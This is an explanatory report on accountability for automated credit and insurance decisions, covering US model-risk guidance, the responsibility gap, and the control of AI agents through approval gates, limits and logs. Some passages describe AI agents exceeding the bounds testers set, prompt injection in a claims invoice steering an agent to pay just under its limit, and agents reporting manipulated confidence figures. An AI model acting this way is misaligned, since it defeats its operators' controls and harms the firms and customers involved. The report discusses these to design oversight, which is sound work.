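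They aren't equally at fault. The committee was entitled to lower the cutoff, and an accurate estimate would have passed the new one as well. Nor do they face the same consequences:

| Who | What they controlled | What they could face |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The data, the variables and the first tests | Discipline by the bank |
| Credit bureau | The accuracy of the file | A lawsuit from the applicant, or a lost client |
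| Credit committee | The cutoff | Criticism from the board, or from examiners if the cutoff is reckless |
| Reviewer | The final result, given four minutes | A warning, a lost bonus or dismissal |
| Manager | The time for each review | Discipline and, in serious cases, a personal fine or a ban from banking |
| Bank | Everything except the bureau's file | Damages, penalties and orders, if it broke the law |

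The condition in the last row matters because the bank may not have broken any law. American law doesn't entitle a creditworthy person to a loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination and requires a notice. A notice listing the unpaid debt would be accurate, since the bank did rely on that debt.

She at least learns about the debt from the notice. She can dispute it with the bureau, which generally has 30 days to investigate, and can sue the bureau if it failed to follow reasonable procedures. The bureau may be the only party she has a claim against, even though it had no part in the loan decision.

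### Independent challenge inside the bank

*Model risk management*, a bank's procedures for testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on, should catch the modeller's mistake. For 15 years the main American text was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after its number at the Federal Reserve. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

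Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need the right incentives, the technical skill to find problems, and enough influence that the developers can't ignore them. A colleague whose bonus depends on launching the model, for example, doesn't have the right incentives.

SR 11-7 also explains why a bank can't leave this to the staff who use the model. These staff tend to question results that hurt their own figures and accept results that help them. In the example, lending staff would have had little reason to complain that the model was too harsh on people with short credit histories. Applicants it wrongly rejected never got loans to default on, so the loss rate looked good.

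On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge and describes three further practices:

- *Validation* checks whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validators examine the design and compare predictions with what happened. They generally do this before the bank first uses the model, but an urgent business need can justify using it earlier with tighter limits.
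- *Monitoring* continues after launch, because products, customers and market conditions change.
- An *inventory* records the models that a bank is developing or using, with enough detail to understand the risk of each one and of all of them together.

A validator could have found the error in the example by comparing predicted and actual defaults among customers with short histories. The comparison requires a lot of customers. If the model predicts a 4% default rate and the true rate is 3%, 1,000 customers would produce about 30 defaults instead of 40, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 customers, there would be about 300 defaults instead of 400, which is very unlikely to be chance.

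Validating the model wouldn't have uncovered the bureau's mix-up in a single file or the reviewer's haste. The guidance mainly addresses harm to the bank. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and wrongly refusing one good customer costs a bank very little.

The two texts differ in several ways:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A *complex* quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
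| Which banks it concerns | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Independence | Incentives are stronger when challengers are separate from developers | Challengers need enough independence to stay objective, but the rigour of validation matters more than the organisation chart |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
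| Status | Guidance that sets out "supervisory expectations" | Guidance that sets no enforceable standards |

The OCC withdrew some older documents on the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). One was its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had warned examiners about excessive overrides.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 doesn't treat simple arithmetic as a model, nor deterministic rule-based software if "no statistical, economic, or financial theories" underpin its design or use. But many fixed rules in lending do rest on such a theory. A bank that derives its lending cutoff from the expected profit on a loan is applying an economic theory, even though the software only compares two numbers.

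The second exclusion covers generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, meaning AI agents. The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI stay within the guidance. Its wording suggests the following results for some common systems:

| System | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A rule that refuses applicants under 18 | No |
| A statistical scorecard | Yes, unless it is too simple to count as "complex" |
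| A cutoff derived from expected profit | Arguably, as part of the scoring system |
| A neural network that estimates default | Yes |
| A language model that summarises loan files | No |
| An AI agent that refuses loans | No |

A system outside the guidance can still cause harm, and the bank is still responsible for managing it. The Wells Fargo error that contributed to hundreds of foreclosures was an overstated fee in a formula, which could be checked without statistical theory. SR 26-2 says that a bank's ordinary risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

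Oddly, the exclusion of agents still leaves a large bank with detailed guidance for a scorecard that only estimates risk, but just one general sentence for an agent that can refuse the loan. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that the old framework, which suited stable statistical models, was a poor fit for language models, but criticizes the agencies for removing it without a replacement.

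### Guidance that no one can enforce

SR 26-2 states that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, it adds that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. This exception explains why the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" won't result in criticism.

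If a bank never validates its scorecard, an examiner can't cite the guidance as a rule that the bank broke. But if the scorecard leads the bank to make loans that threaten its finances, or the bank's notices give applicants false reasons, the examiner can rely on the laws that cover those problems. The examiner's strongest grounds for acting may therefore appear only after the damage is done.

It is also debatable how binding the old guidance was. The American Banker article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, so the conclusion doesn't settle what an examiner could have demanded from a bank. It does suggest that the label "guidance" is a poor indicator of how banks experience a document.

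In April the agencies said they would publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI, according to a Reuters report cited in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general urged Congress that same month to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

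Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

On 4 November, the OCC filled part of the gap by announcing a framework for its own examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems more capable than people. The OCC (2026) prepared the document with the help of AI and says a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

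The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the agency it is given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. It notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. These criteria are a better test of which systems need watching than whether a system counts as a "model". By the same reasoning, a fixed rule that freezes accounts deserves close attention, however simple its code.

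Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a bank may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. This is optional, because this framework doesn't set enforceable requirements either. The American Banker article sets a stricter test of whether a bank could name for its regulator, without making a phone call first, the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes.

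### When many lenders use the same system

An accountable executive may have to answer for software that another company designed. SR 26-2 acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still treats validating the product and monitoring its results as part of sound practice. The OCC is also reconsidering its broader approach to suppliers, and its *2026 bulletins* (2026) include proposed guidance on third-party risk, dated 11 September.

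American mortgages show how far lenders can depend on the same suppliers. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders report which automated underwriting system evaluated each application. Han analysed 24,439,380 credit decisions that 4,487 lenders made between 2019 and 2023 in California, Texas, New York, Florida, Illinois and Pennsylvania. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor dominated in every year.

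| Year | Applications evaluated by an automated system | Desktop Underwriter | Loan Product Advisor | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,929,098 | 63.9% | 15.9% | 79.8% |
| 2020 | 4,818,652 | 64.8% | 23.9% | 88.7% |
| 2021 | 5,149,015 | 64.4% | 25.6% | 90.0% |
| 2022 | 2,085,854 | 61.8% | 22.2% | 84.0% |
| 2023 | 1,582,341 | 55.8% | 21.9% | 77.7% |

These percentages exclude applications that no automated system evaluated. About 68% of the 24.4 million decisions involved an automated system, so the two leading systems evaluated roughly 58% of all decisions.

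Of the 2,376 lenders that used automated underwriting, 52.6% sent more than 90% of their automated evaluations through a single platform, and 35.9% sent more than 99%.

When many lenders share a system, one mistake could affect them all at once and might be hard for them to notice. In 2021, 1,674 lenders used Desktop Underwriter for about 3.3 million applications. If a fault had wrongly turned down one application in every thousand, there would have been about 3,300 wrongful denials, but only two per lender on average. Even a lender that monitored its own results carefully would probably see nothing unusual, but Fannie Mae, or a regulator with data from all the lenders, might spot the pattern.

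Han's figures don't show that anything like this happened. They record which system evaluated an application, not whether the system was right or whether the lender followed it. They also don't show when the systems changed or whether lenders could still rerun old decisions, a problem Han studied separately in experiments on other data. Han therefore calls the concentration a precondition for simultaneous failures, not evidence of them.

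The concentration isn't evidence that lenders chose badly either, since a lender that hopes to sell a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac has good reason to use that company's software. A shared system can also be easier to supervise, because one thorough test covers everyone who uses it. Mortgages are a special case, so the figures can't be applied to credit cards or car loans.

In the example of the wrongful refusal, the bank could complain to the bureau about the stranger's debt and perhaps recover some money. The American Banker article says that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, but gives no source. Where such a cap applies, a supplier whose mistake affects thousands of applicants would owe the bank at most a year's fees, however great the harm. The bank would still have to answer to its customers and its regulator.

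### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they understand how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and so does an operator who misuses it. But a machine that learns can act on rules that neither the maker nor the operator wrote or could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

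The argument fits one part of the example quite well. If the model learned from thousands of past loans to overestimate the risk of people with short credit histories, its developer may not have intended or foreseen the error. But a typical credit model stops learning before the bank uses it, and the bank approves each version, so a validator with enough data could have found the error. Matthias's gap is wider for systems that keep changing after release.

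Many of the failures in credit, fraud and insurance also involved no machine learning. People at Michigan's unemployment agency decided to average wages, and Cigna's managers chose which tests to put on the PxDx list. Responsibility is hard to assign in these cases because of the number of people involved, a problem that can be fixed by organising the work differently.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

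The reviewer of the refused loan is in this position. Their name is on the decision, and an investigator can easily show that the letter was in the file. The four-minute limit on every file is harder to see because none of the files record it. Reviewers often miss errors even when they have more time, so a bank that replaced this reviewer would probably get similar results.

A reviewer who had an hour, saw the letter and ignored it would still deserve criticism. A fair investigation would examine what the reviewer could have known and done in the time available, and whether colleagues under the same conditions did better.

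At Wells Fargo, the pressure came from sales targets rather than software. Employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and by September 2016 the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice. Penalties for the most senior managers came later. The OCC banned the former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking in January 2020, and he agreed to pay $17.5 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, agreed to a ban and a $17 million penalty in 2023.

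### Making a named executive responsible

A company can be made to answer for an automated decision without anyone proving who caused it, much as an employer pays for damage its driver does at work. The company chose to use the software, profits from it and can stop using it. Holding the company responsible determines who must explain the decision, compensate the customer and fix the problem, though it doesn't settle who is morally to blame.

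When a regulator fines a company, shareholders bear the cost, and the managers responsible may already have left. The United Kingdom therefore also holds individuals to account. Its senior managers regime began with banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must show that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

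The case of TSB, a British bank, shows who answers when a supplier is involved. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by Sabis, a company in the same banking group. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the outsourcing properly.

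The regulator only had to show that someone in Abarca's job should have obtained better evidence that the supplier was ready, not that Abarca wrote the faulty software or could have predicted each fault. The same reasoning could apply to a learning model. An executive can find out whether anyone has validated the model, how often reviewers catch planted errors and how long they have for each file, even though the executive can't foresee every mistake the model will make.

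The regime does not penalise an executive who took reasonable steps, even if customers suffered. This can leave no individual answerable for the harm, though the firm may still be. One mistaken refusal would rarely be a serious enough breach to start a case. An executive could also become a crumple zone if the board made them responsible for a system but refused them the money or authority to change it, though the written statement of responsibilities should make that harder to hide.

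In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, questioned human review as a tool for governing AI. They suggested that keeping overall accountability was more important than having a person review each decision, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

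The research on human review makes a good case for holding executives accountable for automated decisions. A reviewer with four minutes per case and no power over the review target can't do much about a faulty model, while an executive can withdraw the model, lower the target or pay for more staff. But accountability mainly affects what executives do before a mistake and what happens to them after it. A loan applicant with a stranger's debt on her credit file still needs somebody to read her letter and approve the loan. In Britain, if the four-minute review of her case didn't count as meaningful, the bank would have to let her ask for a person to review the decision, whichever executive was accountable.

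## When AI agents can carry out the action

An AI agent could have read the letter about the stranger's debt and approved the applicant's loan if the bank had given it access to the file and permission to book loans. With permission to decline applications, it could also have refused her. The system's designers therefore have to decide which actions the agent may take, and what happens before a proposal from the agent takes effect on the customer's account.

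### From a score to a series of steps

A scoring model works from a fixed set of facts and can't look anything up. An agent starts from a goal, such as "process this application", and can change its plan as results come in. It might read the applicant's letter, request a corrected report from the credit bureau, run the bank's scoring model again and book the loan. These steps can vary between runs, and the agent might not open the letter every time.

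An agent acts through its tools. A language model produces text, and the software around it treats some of that text as an instruction to update a record or send a payment. If the bank doesn't connect a payment tool, the agent can't move money, whatever it writes. Darapaneni and colleagues call such limits "action control" and distinguish them from control over access to data.

Many systems split the work among agents. One might summarise the file, a second assess the risk and a third decide. Han proves that if only the first agent sees the file, later ones can't recover anything its summary left out. If the summary omits a letter from the applicant, for example, an agent that checks the final decision can't take the letter into account. Under Han's formula, if each of four handoffs preserves at most 80% of the information about a case, at most 41% can reach the final decision (0.8⁴).

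### What firms allowed in late 2026

In many of the uses that banks describe publicly, agents do preparatory work. At BNY, an agent can read a client's email about a transfer that hasn't settled, pull the records and draft a reply, which a manager reviews before it goes out. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) cites a Microsoft case study for this and also reports that BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents for compliance reviews of small-business loans. These reviews used to take eight to ten hours and now take less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). UBS employees use more than 12,700 personal agents in their daily work, according to PYMNTS's *UBS Employees Run 12,700 AI Agents as Bank Automation Accelerates* (2026), which cites the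 bank's third-quarter results.

These systems are in live use, but the figures measure only speed and volume. A bank deciding whether to give such an agent more authority would need to know how often managers correct its drafts.

Allstate's chief executive has said that a personal assistant for customers, built on agents, is coming, according to *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026). Some insurers now let customers' own agents collect quotes and compare premiums under certain conditions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). In *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots* (O'Hanlon, 2026), the chief executive of Cytora, a software supplier with an obvious interest in the claim, claims that its work for Zurich shows agents have moved past experiments. A survey by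 another supplier, reported in Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026), found that 87% of respondents treated agents as a priority but only 16% had adopted them.

Han says the payment firms Visa and Mastercard are already deploying agents. One use is letting a customer's agent start a purchase.

Banks have been strictest about outside agents. Within one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that these agents couldn't move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorised services can still read balances. Schwab was blocking Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week. At the same time, Schwab was introducing its own tool and JPMorgan was building one to move customers' spare cash.

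The banks' main stated worry is liability. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent developers to decide who should pay when an agent makes a mistake, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). It has also warned customers that they could be responsible for what an agent does with a login they share, subject to consumer protection law, according to *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords to AI assistants* (Keverenge, 2026). A shared password also defeats the bank's identity check, because the agent logs in as the customer. Banks have found agents they had never vetted in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

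The banks also have money at stake. Albu cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If agents began moving that cash to better accounts and the banks had to pay 3% to keep it, it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but a customer might reasonably question whether a bank's own agent would search as thoroughly for better rates elsewhere as an outside agent would.

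### Keeping authority outside the model

A firm can use an agent's judgement without giving it free use of the payment system. Suppose an insurer has an agent handle small claims for damaged phones and luggage. The process could work like this:

1. The agent reads the claim and proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "pay $420 on claim 1182 to the account on file, under clause 4".
2. Fixed software checks which agent sent the request, whether that agent may pay this type of claim and whether the amount is within its limit.
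3. If the action is too large or too serious, it stops at an *approval gate*, a point at which software holds a proposed action until a person permits it.
4. A separate service makes the payment. It accepts only requests that have passed the earlier steps, and the agent never has its password.
5. A log records the proposal, the rules in force, the result of the check, any approval and the payment.

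The fourth step makes the others binding. If the agent could log in to the payment system directly, the limit would only be an instruction it might not follow. In security tests during 2026, agents from several leading AI companies went beyond the bounds their testers intended.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), two of whom work at eBay, describe a system called AgentBound in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*. It treats the agent as untrusted and checks each action the agent proposes against three sets of rules. The first set covers what the agent may do at all. The second contains its owner's instructions about when to act and when to ask. The third describes what the action would change in the receiving system, including whether anyone could reverse it.

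Each set of rules results in permit, review or deny, and the strictest result applies. A person's approval can satisfy a requirement for review but can't overturn a denial. For example, if the insurer has never authorised an agent to pay luggage claims, a manager can't override that by approving a single payment. The insurer would have to change the agent's permissions first.

The agent's permissions should also match those of the person it works for. Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, describes a customer-support agent that uses a tool with broader permissions than the employee who gave it the task has. The employee could then use the agent to do something they couldn't do themselves. Sure also recommends that firms decide in advance how to stop an agent and undo its work.

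AgentBound isn't designed to prevent prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in a document it will read. A dishonest claimant could put such an instruction in a repair invoice. The check would stop the agent from sending the claimant $10,000, but not from proposing a payment just under its limit.

### A $500 limit

Suppose the insurer's agent may pay up to $500 without approval. The check treats its proposals as follows:

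| Proposal | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|
| $420 on a valid claim | Paid | Yes |
| $700 on a valid claim | Held for approval | The customer waits for money they are owed |
| $490 on a claim the policy excludes, because the agent misread it | Paid | No |
| Two payments of $350 on one $700 claim | Paid, unless the limit covers the whole claim | No, since a person should have seen it |
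| Nothing on a valid claim | Refused, unless the agent lacks permission to refuse | No |

If the agent makes the same misreading 100 times, it pays out $49,000, even though no single payment exceeds the agent's limit. The insurer can add a cumulative limit, such as $5,000 a day. The agent could then make ten of these payments, totaling $4,900, before the software held the eleventh.

But a cumulative limit has to leave room for ordinary business. If the agent normally pays $20,000 a day in valid claims, the insurer might set the daily limit at $25,000. Ten mistaken payments of $490 a day would fit under that limit, and the insurer could lose $49,000 in ten days. A separate limit for each type of claim would work better. If the agent usually makes two payments a day under clause 4, twelve would stand out.

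The insurer can estimate where to put the limit for a single payment. If the agent wrongly pays a share *e* of claims and a reviewer catches a share *c* of those mistakes, reviewing a payment of *a* dollars saves *e* × *c* × *a* on average. A review that costs $5 is therefore worthwhile when

*a* > 5 / (*e* × *c*).

If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, the limit should be $500. If the agent's error rate rises to 4%, the limit should fall to $250, and if the rate drops to 1%, the limit can rise to $1,000. (This leaves out valid payments that the reviewer wrongly blocks, which would raise the limit.)

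The formula also assumes that catching one mistake prevents only that mistake. If the agent misreads the same clause every time, a reviewer who spots the first bad payment could prevent the other 99. So it is worth reviewing a few payments below the limit too.

### What a fixed check can establish

A fixed check works well for facts that software can look up, such as the amount, the day's total, whether the claim is still open and whether the bank account belongs to the customer. It works badly when somebody has to interpret the policy.

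Suppose the policy covers sudden damage but excludes wear, and the agent treats a slowly corroded battery as sudden damage. Its proposal cites the sudden-damage clause and an amount under $500. The software could confirm that the clause exists and comes from the current version of the policy, which is useful because Sure warns that an agent may rely on an outdated one. But the software can't determine whether the clause covers the corrosion.

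Kaul and colleagues make a similar point about refunds. An agent may have permission to issue refunds of a certain size even though a particular refund needs a manager's decision or the customer's consent. They propose adding rules for such cases, such as requiring review when the agent's confidence is low. That rule helps only if the confidence figure is reliable. An agent that has misread a policy may still report high confidence, and Kaul and colleagues list manipulated confidence figures among the threats.

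The insurer could write more of the policy into fixed rules. For some claims, the rules could eventually cover the whole policy, and an ordinary decision engine could then handle those claims without an agent. Agents are most useful for claims that are hard to reduce to rules, so those claims are also the hardest to check with rules.

A spending limit protects the insurer's money but not a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, because a refusal requires no immediate payment and so doesn't count towards the limit. The simplest way to protect the customer is to let the agent pay claims but not refuse them, and to send the rest to an employee, as Lemonade says it does with its claims software.

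### Reproducing a decision after the system changes

If a customer complains six months later, the log can show that a payment or refusal passed the check. AgentBound also creates a signed record of the exact rules that applied, so an auditor can run the check again and get the same result. Rerunning the agent is much harder, a problem Han examined in four studies.

The first used 32 invented cases, eight each on credit, trading, money laundering alerts and rebalancing investment portfolios. Han ran every case three times on each of four releases of Claude Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, spanning 185 days. The second release gave the same usual answer as the first in all 32 cases. Agreement then fell to 29 of 32. Every changed answer was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it. Different cases changed in the third release than in the fourth.

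Anthropic had also removed the temperature setting from the newest model Han tested. This setting controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers, and a bank that had set it to zero for its original decisions could no longer do so when rerunning them. In 960 runs on that model, one answer differed from the usual one for its case, changing a clear credit approval to a referral. Few loan officers are likely to be that consistent. Han presents the result only as proof that exact repetition isn't guaranteed, because one deviation is too few to estimate a rate.

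The second study kept the cases and the model the same but changed how many agents worked on each case. With randomness set to zero, a single agent gave the same answers on every run, and so did a group of ten, but the two agreed in only 16 of the 32 cases. An engineer who rearranges the agents could therefore change a bank's lending policy without the credit committee's approval.

Han then allowed normal randomness and tested groups of up to 50 agents, running each case five times. With one agent, 91% of answers matched the usual answer for the case. The share fell to 75% with five agents and recovered to 88% with 40. The recovery was misleading because the larger group gave different cases the same answer. It escalated all eight money laundering alerts, while a single agent had cleared some. A commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, also distinguished less between cases when Han added agents.

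Han acknowledges that the agents' assigned roles may have influenced the results. Some agents had to look for risks or challenge the emerging consensus, which could push a group towards caution. Adding agents also gave the system more text to process, so the study can't isolate the effect of passing information down a chain.

The third study used a simple statistical model rather than an agent. Han fitted the model to 5,808 real applications for home equity credit lines, refitted it to 7,745, and compared the two versions on 1,937 others. The two versions ranked applicants almost equally well, but 23 decisions (1.2%) changed. All 23 applicants' original scores were within 0.0161 of a cutoff. At that rate, a lender that kept only the new version would get a different result for about 1,200 of every 100,000 past decisions it reran. A lender can avoid this by keeping the old version, which is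 easy if it owns the model but may be impossible if it rents it.

The fourth study used 32 of those real applications and ran each one five times through two small language models on Han's own equipment. The original statistical model had approved 10 of the applicants, referred 10 to a person and refused 12.

| Arrangement | Answers matching the usual one for the case | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|
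| Smaller model, one agent, no randomness | 100% | Approve 32 |
| Smaller model, ten agents, no randomness | 98% | Approve 2, refer 15, refuse 15 |
| Smaller model, 50 agents, normal randomness | 74% | Refer 2, refuse 30 |
| Larger model, 50 agents, normal randomness | 83% | Refer 30, refuse 2 |

The system in the first row was perfectly consistent because it approved everybody. A bank that tested only whether its agent repeated its decisions would have given it a perfect score. To notice the problem, the bank would need to include test cases where approval is the wrong decision.

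The invented cases show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen at banks. Even if the cases were a random sample of a bank's work, three changes in 32 would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 25%. The fourth study used real applications, but it is just as small and compares the agents' results with those of an earlier model, not with whether borrowers repaid. Its language models are also far weaker than the ones a bank would probably choose, and few banks would use 50 agents on one loan. The third study is the most solid, but it covers ordinary scoring.

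Han concludes that a firm should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the records it keeps change materially. In the claims example, an insurer that set its $500 limit after measuring a 2% error rate doesn't know whether that rate still holds after an update. If a supplier won't preserve old versions, Han advises running the model in-house or delegating less to it.

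### Approval, limits or wider delegation

In the opinion article *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026), Larry Cao argues that besides assessing an agent's capabilities, a bank has to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of an error and who can intervene. People who agree on that list still disagree about how often a person should approve an action before the agent carries it out.

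Bank of America holds that a person should approve any money leaving an account. Many customers seem to want something similar, since PYMNTS found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's September draft code for its AI models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a model trained on the code could misread an insurance policy, so an insurer would still need outside checks.

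Approval is the best protection against an action that nobody can undo, but it becomes expensive when many actions need it. If an insurer's agents propose 5,000 payments a day and 4% need approval, ten-minute reviews take about 33 hours a day, which is the work of about four full-time employees. If 20% need approval, the insurer needs about 21 employees. If it keeps only four, they have to cut each review to about two minutes.

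In SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), Jason Bloomberg, who advises companies on technology, argues that people who supervise systems that are rarely wrong eventually stop paying attention, and that agents can do damage before managers can meet. Research on automation bias supports the first point. Bloomberg recommends that agents assist people but never make decisions that directly affect the business. This avoids relying on inattentive approvers, but firms lose much of the saving that makes them want agents.

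A second approach is to let agents act within tight limits and check their work afterwards. Suppose the claims agent makes ten mistaken payments of $490 a day, and the insurer reviews a random 5% of all payments each evening. If reviewers always recognise the mistake, they have a 40% chance of finding one on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. By then the agent has made $24,500 in mistaken payments. If reviewers recognise the mistake only half the time, the five-day chance is 72%. Once they find one, they can find the rest using a log that records the clause behind each payment.

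Letting an agent act and reviewing the action afterwards suits small payments, where the insurer can absorb the loss. It works badly for instant transfers, because the money is usually gone before the review. A wrongly refused loan is a harder case, because the bank can reverse the refusal the following week but the applicant may have lost the house by then. Bloomberg objects to tight limits on agents because the business will keep pressing to loosen them.

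The argument for wider delegation is based on measured results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when AI outperformed people, combining the two usually did worse than the AI alone. If an agent wrongly decides 3% of claims and experienced staff wrongly decide 6%, requiring staff to make the decisions doubles the number of customers who get a wrong one. A firm that ignores such a result because it prefers human control exposes its customers to those additional errors.

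However, the average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Sixty mistakes by staff in 1,000 claims would probably be scattered, while an agent's thirty might all come from misreading one clause, so that nearly everyone with that type of claim gets the wrong answer. The firm also needs true outcomes to measure against, which are scarce for refused loans and blocked payments. The measurement applies only to one version of the model in one arrangement, as Han's studies show. A US bank would have to set its own standard for this, since the federal guidance on model risk excludes agents.

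The evidence for delegating more to AI agents is strongest for frequent, small, reversible actions whose results appear quickly, and much weaker for refusing a mortgage or closing an account.

Whichever approach a firm takes, somebody may have to interrupt the agent. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, 2026).

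If employees can stop an agent but don't approve each payment beforehand, somebody has to notice a problem before they can step in. The agent could make 100 payments before an employee opened the first complaint, so the insurer also needs software that pauses the agent when payments of one type rise sharply.

Stopping an agent suddenly can also cause problems. If an employee halts the claims agent after it has sent $490 but before it has marked the claim as paid, the next agent to open the file may pay again. The payment service can prevent this by keeping its own record of paid claims and rejecting the second request.
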